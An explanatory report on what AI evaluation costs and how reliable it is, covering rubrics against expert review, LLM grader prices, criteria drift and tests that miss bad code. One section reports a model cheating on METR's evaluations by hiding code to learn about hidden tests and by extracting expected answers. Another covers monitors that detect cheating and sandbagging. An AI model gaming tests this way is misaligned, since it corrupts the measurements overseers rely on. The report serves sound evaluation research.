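n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.03² ≈ 1,067

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level, and the two 0.5s assume that half of the notes are acceptable, which requires the largest sample. Seven versions would require 7,469 reviews. At 3 minutes each, the reviews would take about 373 hours, or 41% of the 919 hours spent on the rubrics. The two approaches would take the same time if each review took about 7.4 minutes.

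| Minutes per review | Hours per version | Hours for seven versions | Versions before review takes more than 919 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53 | 373 | 18 |
| 5 | 89 | 622 | 11 |
| 10 | 178 | 1,245 | 6 |
| 15 | 267 | 1,867 | 4 |

The 3 minutes is an assumption and is probably too low. A clinician can read the median transcript, which has 419 words, in about two minutes, but must also read the draft and check the chart. The longest transcript has 9,402 words. For comparison, a judgement took 11.4 minutes on average in the Remote Labor Index and more than an hour in GDPval.

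The calculation also assumes one reader per note, and a second would double the hours. It leaves out the time needed to recruit and train reviewers. It assumes every verdict is correct, although reviewers differ in leniency. If clinicians differ as much as the HealthBench physicians did, dividing the notes among twenty of them would widen the margin of error from 3 points to about 4. However, if 90% of a system's notes are acceptable, a sample of only about 384 is enough.

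Sampling would also have produced a first result sooner. Split among twenty clinicians, the 53 hours of reading would take each of them less than three hours, whereas writing the rubrics took five months. But the developers would need the clinicians again for every new version, while with finished rubrics they need only the grader.

### What a sample leaves out

A sample gives an average but not a score for every output. With the rubrics, developers can compare two versions visit by visit and look for cases where the newer one did worse. If they drew a separate random sample of 1,067 notes from each version, only about 56% of the visits would have a note in both samples. Many of those comparisons would rest on a single note from each version, so any difference could easily be due to chance.

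Reviewers could instead read one note from every visit in each version. That takes only 823 reviews but widens the margin to 3.4 points.

Expert review of a random sample also gives imprecise estimates for small groups. About 36 visits were of high clinical severity, and all 360 notes that a version writes for them are scored with the rubrics. A random sample of 1,067 notes would include about 47 of those, so the share that are acceptable could be estimated only to within 14 percentage points. Developers can sample more of the severe cases, but they have to decide in advance which groups matter.

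Comparing two versions also takes more reviews than measuring one. With a separate sample of 1,067 for each version, the margin of error on the difference between their pass rates is about 4.2 points, so a 10-point improvement would be clear but a 2-point one could be noise. The margin would be narrower if the same reviewer read both versions' notes on a visit.

### A fairer comparison

The table above favours review, because it compares a sample of reviews with two rubrics for every visit plus all the unused ones. Developers can limit the number of rubrics too. Suppose both approaches use the same visits and score one note per visit in each version. A rubric takes 17.7 minutes per visit, once. A review takes 3 minutes per visit, every time there is a new version. Leaving scoring costs aside, the two are equal after:

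17.7 / 3 ≈ 6 versions

The number of visits doesn't affect the break-even point, because both costs rise in proportion to it. Writing two rubrics per visit raises the break-even point from about six versions to about twelve, while a 6-minute review lowers it to about three. Sampled review can therefore cost less than rubrics for a system that changes a few times, but rubrics soon become cheaper for one that changes every week.

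This assumes that developers keep testing on the same visits. A rubric written for one visit can't be used for another, so if developers tested every version on new visits, experts would spend 17.7 minutes per visit writing rubrics, compared with 3 minutes reviewing the output. Case-specific rubrics would then never save time. A rubric that covers a whole class of tasks, such as the six-point scale for school essays in RAND's study, can be reused on new cases.

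### RAND's estimate

Dev and colleagues at RAND estimated the price of scoring alone, using the same non-expert graders they had compared with GPT-4.1.

| Material | Time per person | Cost per person | GPT-4.1's time | GPT-4.1's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 essays | 5 hours | $300 | 10 seconds | $0.19 |
| 48 biology answers | 4 hours | $240 | 16 seconds | $0.16 |

For both the biology answers and the essays, the model cost at least 1,500 times less than humans at RAND's own rate of $60 an hour. At about $16 an hour, the rate the crowd-work platform Prolific recommends, including its fee, the model would cost about 400 times less for the biology answers. For the essays, RAND reports that the model would cost 726 times less, but its figures of $79.90 for humans and $0.19 for the model imply about 420.

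The model's cost is based on OpenAI's July 2025 prices, with a discount for repeated text. The estimate compares s with r and leaves out A, because it takes the rubrics as given and assumes that experts have already graded the answers developers need to check the grader. If no graded answers exist, collecting them could cost far more than the scoring.

Experts would usually charge more than these graders, but they might work faster or notice more, so the ratio for expert review could be higher or lower. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives rough figures from earlier literature of $1,000 or more per 1,000 items for human evaluation and $10 to $50 for an LLM grader. The $1,000 figure is low for expert work, because $1 per item buys only 36 seconds at $100 an hour.

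### What automated grading costs elsewhere

RAND's essays are cheap to grade because they are short and need only one score each. Grading costs more when outputs are longer, there are more criteria, or the grader has more background material to read.

Rao and Callison-Burch paid $130.06 for 5,586 verdicts on research reports in their test of Autorubric. The system that wrote the longest reports was the most expensive to evaluate. In their later comparison of graders, which used much shorter material, they paid between $0.37 and $4.11 per 1,000 verdicts, depending on the model.

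PaperBench is among the more expensive benchmarks to grade. Starace and colleagues estimate that using o3-mini to grade one attempt at replicating a paper costs about $66. The grader receives the paper, the whole rubric and the agent's files for every criterion, and an average rubric has 416 criteria. Grading only the code costs about $10.

Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) reduced the cost of grading *ProfBench*, a benchmark of professional reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, by choosing a cheaper grader. They compared dozens of graders on about half of the benchmark's 7,347 verdicts and chose an open model from OpenAI, which cost $0.70 for the whole set.

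| Material | Grader | Approximate price per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ProfBench reports | gpt-oss-120b | 0.02 cents |
| Short outputs in the later comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch | Three current models | 0.04 to 0.4 cents |
| RAND's essays | GPT-4.1 | 0.4 cents |
| Research reports in the Autorubric test | Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 cents |
| PaperBench attempts | o3-mini | 16 cents |

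The verdicts aren't equivalent, since an essay score covers more than a yes-or-no verdict on one criterion. Several of the models are also old, so the prices are more useful for seeing what makes grading expensive than for setting a budget.

More expensive graders aren't reliably better. On ProfBench, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $41.46 and did no better than the $0.70 grader on a measure that combines agreement with experts and even-handedness between models. Claude Sonnet 4 cost $62.64 with extended reasoning and did worse. On PaperBench, GPT-4o cost nearly twice as much as o3-mini and agreed less with human markers.

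*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that replacing a panel of graders with its cheapest members changed scores by only 0.019 on average. The rubrics came from exams and included the official answers, which makes grading much easier. Cheap graders may be less reliable in other settings, since the smallest model RAND tested made much larger errors than GPT-4.1.

### What it costs to write criteria

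Experts' time is the main expense for most of these benchmarks. Each ProfBench task took an expert 10 to 20 hours, so the 80 tasks took roughly 800 to 1,600 hours. That includes devising the task, writing 15 to 60 criteria and marking three responses, but apparently not the time of the reviewers who checked the work at every stage. The reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement, which helps explain why the tasks took so long.

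PaperBench's rubrics took weeks to write, but grading an attempt by hand takes an expert tens of hours, so automated grading saves money quickly once a rubric exists. At $100 an hour, 20 hours of expert grading costs $2,000, about 30 times the $66 for the LLM grader. The ratio in RAND's estimate is far larger, at 1,500 times.

Chen and colleagues call the cost of expert-written criteria prohibitive. One of their examples is HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. HealthBench is public, so other developers can use its criteria without paying to have them written. Wang and colleagues put the cost of one full run with OpenAI's o3 at up to $300. A company that needs criteria for testing its own clinical-note system on its own patient visits has to pay the full cost of writing them.

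Models can reduce the work by writing first drafts. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents edit PowerPoint files, two models drafted the rubrics and the code that applies them. Six experts then revised the drafts in two rounds. Developing the rubrics still took about 150 hours of human work.

Adapting existing criteria is another way to save time. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) used a model to adapt part of HealthBench to Japanese healthcare, for example by replacing foreign emergency numbers and treatment guidelines. Specialists accepted the model's version of 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch. But a specialist still had to review every case, and two more physicians then checked each one independently.

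## How criteria change once experts see outputs

Writing criteria once and reusing them saves expert time only if the expert still wants those criteria after seeing the system's outputs. Often she will want to change them. A physician may ask for notes that record every drug change, and realise only when a draft lists a brother's diabetes as the patient's own that she should also have asked for each illness to be attributed to the right person. Some researchers go further and claim that no one can complete a set of criteria before seeing outputs.

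### The EvalGen study

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues introduced the term criteria drift after watching nine people use EvalGen, their tool for building automated checks. In EvalGen, a language model suggests criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. The model then writes candidate checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for an LLM grader. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and for each criterion EvalGen keeps the check that best matches those marks.

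The nine participants had all built LLM systems for companies or products. The researchers gave them 100 tweets and a prompt instructing OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each tweet and describe each entity in a sentence. The prompt also prohibited extracting hashtags as entities. Participants had up to 40 minutes with the tool, and one changed the task to judging the sentiment of the tweets.

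Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two of them had a criterion that the extracted entities be proper nouns. At first they failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

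Participants also disagreed about what the rule on hashtags meant. If a tweet mentioned Nike only as "#Nike", one participant didn't want the company extracted at all, while another was happy with "Nike" as long as the output left out the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which only looked for the symbol. The participant who wanted Nike left out realized this only after marking several outputs. Another, who was also unsure about hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

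Reviewers can change their criteria without changing how they mark. One participant twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier marks. Developers who later chose a grader because it agreed with those marks would be selecting for a standard the participant no longer held.

### Whether complete criteria are impossible

Shankar and colleagues infer from these observations that people cannot fully determine their criteria before judging outputs. They doubt that another hour or two would have been enough for participants to settle their criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs, so new outputs would prompt further changes. They compare this to the way new court cases keep raising questions about a legal standard.

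The study is good evidence that people who write criteria quickly will want to revise them, but it can't establish that nobody could have written complete criteria in advance. It had only nine participants, and nearly all worked on a task the researchers had assigned. None needed the lists of entities for anything. Someone tracking brand mentions would probably know from the start whether "#Nike" counts. The participants were experts in building LLM systems, not in the subject matter of the task.

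Participants also put little work into their criteria before seeing outputs. They generally began by looking over the table of 100 outputs. Six then asked EvalGen to suggest criteria, one wrote a single criterion before asking for suggestions, and two marked some outputs first. So the study did not test how complete a list a careful author could write in advance. Some of the trouble was already visible in the prompt, because participants read "do not extract hashtags" in two ways and the wording allows both. A careful author might have noticed this without reading any outputs.

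It is also unclear whether changing "all" to "most" improved the proper-noun criterion. The prompt asked for well-known entities that appear in a source like Wikipedia, which has articles on many things that aren't proper nouns, so the original criterion may have been too strict. Or the two participants may have lowered their standard to what GPT-3.5 Turbo could do. The researchers had no independent standard for deciding between these explanations.

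Researchers could better assess the claim that criteria never settle by counting the new criteria that each batch of outputs prompts. If the fifth batch of 20 outputs prompted almost none, the criteria would be complete enough for practical use, even though later outputs could still prompt more. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that their participants didn't have time for many rounds. Only three went back to revise their criteria, though more than half said they would have liked to.

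Later work nevertheless treats drift as established. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) criticises several evaluation tools for requiring users to specify criteria at the start, and presents Attune, a tool that helps users derive criteria from outputs. It adds that, to score outputs, users also have to work out which criteria are common to outputs with the same score and which separate high scores from low ones.

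### What experts add before and after seeing outputs

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) answers part of the objection to EvalGen by studying subject experts. The participants included five dietitians with an average of twelve years' experience and five mathematics teachers with an average of eight. There were also ten lay users, half of whom had received nutrition advice and half help with mathematics. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote criteria for the same tasks.

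Each participant worked on three scenarios. The nutrition scenarios concerned a breakfast cereal, Crohn's disease and weight loss. In the mathematics scenarios, an AI tutor had to give a hint, respond to a student's error or explain a concept in algebra. Participants first read only the prompt and spent about ten minutes writing criteria. They then spent about 15 minutes reading three models' answers and revising or adding to their criteria. The models went through the same two stages.

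Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote criteria that depended on professional knowledge. One wanted recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of that for both fibre and protein. Others asked for safe calorie deficits or listed diets to avoid. The teachers specified which solution strategy a hint should mention and how a tutor should describe a student's mistake. Lay users asked for affordable food, plain language and clear layout. The models' criteria mostly restated the prompt, for example by requiring advice suited to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease.

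The table gives the average number of nutrition criteria per person or model on four topics. The "after" figures include new and revised criteria.

| Topic | Dietitians, before | Dietitians, after | Lay users, before | Lay users, after | Models, before | Models, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the client follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
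| Understandable wording | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The criteria on follow-up questions are a good example of what experts contribute at the first stage. A dietitian doesn't need to see a bad answer to know that she can't advise a client well without asking about his eating history. The models never wrote such a criterion, and the lay users wrote very few, all after seeing the answers.

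The dietitians focused more on presentation after seeing the answers. On average, 0.4 of the 22.4 criteria they each wrote beforehand concerned clarity, format or tone, compared with 7.4 of the 25.6 they each wrote or revised afterwards. The teachers had no criteria on visual formatting beforehand and an average of 1.8 afterwards. Lay users had asked for clear formatting from the start, so using experts is an expensive way to obtain these criteria.

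In the second stage, experts also added criteria that mattered for safety. After seeing an answer that recommended a paleo diet and carb cycling (alternating high and low carbohydrate intake), one dietitian added a criterion that ruled out both. Another required the answer to call a cereal's sugar content "high" instead of "likely high" when it exceeded 20% of the daily value. A list of forbidden diets will probably always miss some. A broader criterion, such as one against any diet that cuts out whole food groups without a medical reason, might have covered the paleo diet in advance.

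Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts first write criteria from the task alone and then, if the budget allows, review outputs slowly for errors and omissions. They suggest collecting lay users' criteria during ordinary usability tests and having models write criteria only before seeing outputs. Nobody has yet tested this workflow in practice.

The evidence that experts do their best work at the first stage also has limits. It comes from ten experts, and the researchers judged the criteria by reading them, without testing which ones produce better scores. No group spent the extra 15 minutes thinking without seeing answers, so some later criteria may have come from having more time. The models date from 2024 and received a minimal prompt, so newer models with better instructions might write less generic criteria.

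### When criteria copy the outputs

Szymanski and colleagues also found that the groups' criteria became more alike once the groups saw the answers, because all of them wrote criteria about features the answers already had. After reading an answer that began by saying the cereal was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian added a criterion that an answer should say right away whether a product is ideal. Experts who read answers with bullet points or an encouraging tone began to ask for those features too.

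Everyone read the same three answers, so some agreement between groups was likely. Such agreement usually suggests that a criterion is sound, but here it may only mean that the groups noticed the same feature. Participants were also asked to note what they liked and disliked in each answer, which encouraged criteria based on features of those answers.

The models' criteria followed the answers most closely, sometimes against the experts' judgement. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step so that the student could attempt the rest. After reading answers that went further, GPT-4o added a criterion that rewards a breakdown of the next steps. A grader using that criterion would give credit for what the teacher considered a fault. A dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term "glycemic index" (a measure of how quickly food raises blood sugar), but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's criterion called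 for an explanation of how refined grains relate to it.

Seeing outputs can reveal a missing criterion, but it can also lead experts to fit their criteria to what the system happens to do. Szymanski and colleagues ask how far the changes they saw were genuine drift and how far they resembled overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training data and does badly on anything new. The answer probably varies by criterion. The dietitian who ruled out carb cycling had found a danger to clients, whereas a criterion asking for bullet points, written after an expert has read a neat list, may reflect only that she liked the list.

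More exposure to outputs doesn't necessarily make people better judges. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators assessed chatbot answers over several rounds. Over the first two rounds, they became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. In the second, they paid more attention to references but tended to trust an answer because it cited many sources, regardless of whether they were authentic or relevant.

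### The case for fixing criteria first

Scientists face a similar problem when they choose how to analyse a study after seeing its results. One remedy is preregistration, which means publishing the design and planned analysis beforehand. According to *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, this prevents the results from affecting those decisions. Without it, even honest researchers can be biased, for instance by favouring evidence for what they already believe or feeling in hindsight that they expected a result all along.

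*Measuring transparency in the social sciences* describes circular reasoning in which a researcher runs many tests on a dataset, finds a relationship, turns it into a hypothesis, and then "tests" the hypothesis on the same data.

Developers who choose criteria after seeing the scores can make the same mistake. Suppose two versions of a note-writing system are equally good, and a physician proposes ten reasonable criteria. By chance alone, each criterion is equally likely to favour either version, independently of the others. The probability that at least three favour the new version is:

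1 − (1 + 10 + 45) / 1,024 ≈ 95%

Suppose developers compare two versions of a system on ten criteria, and the new version has an independent 50% chance of winning on each. If they choose three criteria in advance, the new version has a 1 in 8 chance of winning on all three. If they choose after seeing the results, they can nearly always find three on which it wins. This can happen without anyone cheating, because each of the ten criteria is easy to defend.

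Specific criteria also help. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* explains that a more specific prediction gives a more severe test because it can fail in more ways. Similarly, a vague criterion is easier to interpret generously once the results are known. However, Szymanski and colleagues found that participants sometimes left a criterion broad on purpose, to mark a point that people should discuss.

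A relationship that a researcher finds by searching through data may be a coincidence, but a criterion is no less sound for being found late. It is wrong to record a brother's diabetes as the patient's own, however the physician came to think of that criterion. The score on the drafts that prompted the criterion is less trustworthy, though, because the physician added a criterion for an error that happened to occur in those drafts and none for equally common errors that didn't.

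*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* also argues that statistical inference can be valid without preregistration. For evaluation, it matters whether the outputs being scored influenced the choice of criteria. Criteria written late can still give a fair score if the experts wrote them without seeing those outputs or their scores.

### Revising on one set of outputs and scoring another

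Developers can therefore let experts revise the criteria on one set of outputs, then freeze the criteria and use them to score another set. This follows the distinction in *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data* between exploratory research, which generates ideas, and confirmatory research, which tests them. Both are useful, but it is a mistake to present exploratory research as confirmatory.

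Suppose developers have draft notes from 240 visits and randomly set 200 aside. A physician reads the other 40 using a rubric meant for any visit. She finds three drafts that attribute a relative's illness to the patient, so she adds a criterion against this error.

Another of her criteria requires the note to give a reason for every drug change, and only 22 of the 40 drafts meet it. She considers requiring a reason for most changes instead, a standard that 34 drafts would meet. She could also write an exception for each of the remaining six drafts, for example for a cream that the patient used for only a week. The developers score the 200 new drafts under all three versions of the criterion.

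| Version of the criterion | 40 drafts used for revising | 200 new drafts |
|---|---|---|
| A reason for every drug change | 22 (55%) | 108 (54%) |
| A reason for most drug changes | 34 (85%) | 166 (83%) |
| A reason for most drug changes, with six exceptions | 40 (100%) | 172 (86%) |

The exceptions raised the pass rate from 85% to 100% on the drafts they were written for, but only from 83% to 86% on new drafts.

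The new drafts can't show whether "most" is an acceptable standard. Changing "every" to "most" raises the pass rate by about 30 points in both sets, because the system omits reasons equally often in each. A separate scoring set corrects for criteria that fit particular outputs, but not for criteria that fit the system's habits. The physician has to decide by asking what the next doctor needs. If the note doesn't say that lisinopril gave the patient a cough, another doctor may prescribe it again, which is a good reason to keep "every". If she still prefers "most", the developers can report both pass rates, 54% with "every" and 83% with "most", so that readers don't mistake the change in the criterion for an improvement in the system.

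The physician is less likely to accept one system's recurring patterns as normal if the revision set also includes notes by other systems and by doctors, with the sources hidden. If the developers want to compare two versions, the set should contain drafts from both. Otherwise, the criteria may cover the faults of only one.

The set also has to be large enough to include the important errors. Forty random drafts have only a 33% chance of including an error that occurs in 1% of drafts, so for rare errors the physician still has to rely on what she knew before reading the drafts.

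If each rubric covers a single visit, like those the clinicians wrote after comparing sample notes, the scoring set must contain only new draft notes for those same visits.

Separate sets offer less protection if the expert already knows the system. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* makes this point about researchers who return to a familiar dataset, since preregistration can't remove what they already know about it. Similarly, a physician who uses the note-writing system every day has seen how it tends to write, even if she has never read the 200 drafts.

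EvalGen doesn't fully separate the outputs used to choose checks from those used to test them. Its report card compares the chosen checks with the same marks that EvalGen used to choose them, so the match will tend to look better than it would on new outputs. Participants then ran the checks on all 100 outputs, including those they had marked. In a separate test without participants, Shankar and colleagues gave EvalGen 16 marked outputs for each of two tasks and reported results for the full sets of 84 and 100 outputs. The chosen checks caught 33% of the bad outputs in a medical task and 73% in a task on product descriptions. A person had approved the criteria for both tasks, so human approval doesn't guarantee that the resulting checks will catch most failures.

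People's scoring standards can change even when the wording of the criteria doesn't. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) measured this by having participants rate the same control idea in two waves, along with research ideas from an AI system. The researchers subtracted the change in each participant's control rating from that participant's second-wave ratings of the AI's ideas. If someone rated the control idea 4 in the first wave and 5 in the second, an AI idea they rated 6 in the second wave would count as 5. This correction assumes that the person became more generous towards every idea by the same amount. That is a lot to infer from one control idea, and using several would make the correction more dependable.

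Experts may still notice a new kind of failure while checking the scoring set. The developers can then report the score under the frozen criteria, describe the new failure separately, and add a criterion for the next round. If they add it immediately and rescore the same outputs, the scoring set becomes a second revision set, and they need new outputs for a fair score.

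## Failures that fixed criteria miss and failures that reviewers miss

When experts notice a new kind of failure in outputs that have already been scored, the criteria have missed it. The most direct measurements of how often this happens come from software, where researchers can run a test suite on the same code that a human reviewer judges.

### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source software projects. An AI agent changes the code to resolve an issue, and an automated grader runs tests on the change. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the grader's results with the decisions of four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models, of which 265 had passed the tests, and decided whether to merge each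 change or send it back. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each change, though the style of the code may sometimes have revealed this.

Maintainers also send back good work. METR therefore mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. To allow for this, METR divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

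On average, the share of changes that passed the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share that maintainers would merge, or 24.2 points higher after the adjustment. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and about 23% were good enough to merge, so maintainers rejected about 60% of the changes that passed. After the adjustment, the rejection rate is about 42%, which METR describes as roughly half.

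The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written changes as often as good human ones and never accept a bad change by mistake. If they accepted 10% of the bad ones, the adjusted share of bad changes would rise from 42% to 49%. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. The true rate could be between about 54% and 80%, which would put the adjusted share of bad changes between 27% and 51%.

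Fussiness over details explains only part of the gap. The maintainers estimated how close each change was to being mergeable, and they put about 85% of the human changes at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted every change that reached the 80% mark as a success, the unadjusted pass rate for AI-written changes was still 23.8 percentage points higher under the tests than under the maintainers' ratings.

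The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the change didn't resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't work properly. Many of the additional passes from Claude Opus 4, a later model, had only quality problems. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. The changes that didn't work are the most serious for the test suite, because its main purpose is to check whether the code works.

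METR had found a larger gap in a 2025 pilot. In its *Research Update*, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of its attempts, including four that had passed every test, and judged that none was ready to merge.

| Problem | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
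|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

The researchers estimated that the four passing attempts would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix. The original programmers had averaged 1.3 hours per task, so the agent had probably done useful work even though none of it was finished. Passing the tests seemed to be weak evidence of good documentation or formatting, but four attempts are too few to be sure.

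The 2026 study was a better test because it used real maintainers, concealed the source of each change, covered 95 issues and had a human baseline. It was also more lenient towards the agents, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which were a problem in all four passing attempts in the pilot. The tasks were also much smaller, with human solutions that changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the pilot.

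METR warns against reading the results as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had a single attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after a reviewer's comments. Better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without their normal automated checks. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The evidence that the gap grew over time is weak, and it mostly disappears when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release.

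Most of the problems in both studies were also foreseeable. For example, a maintainer could easily write a criterion that a change must follow the project's formatting rules, and an LLM grader could apply it to every change. METR compared reviewers with tests, not with a full rubric, so its results show how much tests miss, not how much a carefully written rubric would miss. The tests seldom failed good work. Maintainers reviewed a small set of changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid solutions to only one issue.

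### When the score depends on how the system got it

In several runs of the pilot, the agent found the human programmer's finished solution online. METR noticed this when it checked the runs by hand, and excluded the affected runs. Similar behaviour was a much bigger problem a year later, when METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

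METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task rules out. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

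| How METR counts attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The same runs can give different success rates depending on how evaluators count cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the evaluators discard the four cheating attempts, the rate is three out of six, or 50%.

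The effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was so large partly because METR has few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. Only five would take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

An automated scorer that checks only for the right answer gives the same credit whether the model solved the task or stole the answer. Without evidence from the runs themselves, METR would have had only the figure of more than 270 hours, and no reason to doubt it except that it was implausibly high. But the runs couldn't establish what the model is capable of. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so the 11.3-hour estimate, which counts detected cheating as failure, may be too low.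 Any cheating METR missed counts as success, which pushes the estimate up.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it also says readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

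*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that benchmark designers can't anticipate every exploit, so it isn't enough for developers to close loopholes as they learn of them. Evaluators can use the log, the full record of an agent's actions, to see how it achieved a result, which the score alone doesn't show. This argument is convincing for agents with access to files and the internet. It is weaker for a system that only drafts a clinical note, because nearly everything that matters is in the draft.

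### How many outputs someone has to read

A reviewer can only notice an unforeseen failure if it turns up in the outputs she reads. If a failure occurs in a share p of outputs, the probability that a random sample of n contains at least one case is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs in 1 of 1,000 outputs, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of containing at least one case, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. If reviewers notice only 60% of the cases they read, they need to read about 5,000 outputs for a 95% chance of finding one, because the effective rate falls to 0.6 in 1,000.

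| Outputs read | Chance that the sample contains the failure | Chance that a reviewer who notices 60% of cases finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 45% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 95% |

Reviewing 5,000 outputs at 3 minutes each takes 250 hours. Finding one case may not be enough, because a reviewer could dismiss it as a fluke. For a 95% chance of noticing at least two cases, reviewers would have to read about 7,900 outputs.

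An LLM grader can apply a written criterion to 100,000 outputs. If about 100 of them contain the failure that the criterion describes, a good grader can flag most of those. But someone must first have thought of the failure and written the criterion.

The grader will also flag some harmless outputs. METR (2025) measured how well models detect cheating and deliberate underperformance in MALT, a dataset of agent records. The best models caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the good ones. At those rates, a grader would flag 80 to 90 of the 100 real cases and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless outputs. A person confirming the cases would have to check nearly 5,100 outputs, about as many as in the random sample. The flagged outputs would contain 80 to 90 real cases, compared with about five in 5,000 random outputs.

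Those detection rates may be too optimistic for failures in general. METR found the natural examples of cheating in MALT through keyword searches, unusual scores and automated classification, so the dataset is weighted towards cheating that is fairly easy to find. METR produced most of the examples of underperformance by instructing a model to underperform, and these were often obvious. METR says that good results on MALT are neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a monitor would detect real-world risks.

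The list of behaviours in MALT grew as reviewers read the records, which is a useful kind of criteria drift. They started with labels for cheating and underperformance, then added more for what they found, such as solutions written only for known test cases and signs that a model realised it was being tested.

### What reviewers don't look for

The figure of 60% is only an assumption, and people can do much worse at noticing something they aren't looking for. In a 2013 experiment, Drew and colleagues asked radiologists and novices to search lung scans for suspicious nodules, having inserted a picture of a gorilla into a handful of the images. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that only four of the 24 radiologists and none of the novices noticed it.

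Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, a failure to notice something in plain view because attention is elsewhere. Unlike automation bias, it doesn't depend on a machine's suggestion. If reviewers of AI outputs noticed unexpected failures as rarely as the radiologists noticed the gorilla, they would have to read about 18,000 outputs, rather than 5,000, to have a 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs in 1 in 1,000 outputs.

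That is probably too pessimistic for most reviews. A gorilla has no medical meaning, so a radiologist who overlooked it could still have done the assigned task perfectly. Because the study had only 24 participants, the true rate of noticing could be anywhere from about 7% to 36%. Radiologists do look for some things outside the main purpose of a scan. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* explains that their training covers such incidental findings, and that they may have specific search strategies for them. A physician who reviews draft notes might likewise check every drug dose out of habit, even if the review form doesn't require it.

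*Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, found five radiology studies of this problem, some of which used findings that matter to patients, such as a large breast mass, rather than a gorilla. The review also describes a related problem, in which radiologists who notice one abnormality in an image may be less likely to notice others. A physician who finds a wrong dose in a draft note could similarly stop looking and miss an invented family history two lines later.

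Expertise doesn't reliably prevent inattentional blindness. Among people counting passes in a basketball game, skilled players were more likely than novices to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports this result but also argues that expertise can make the problem worse.

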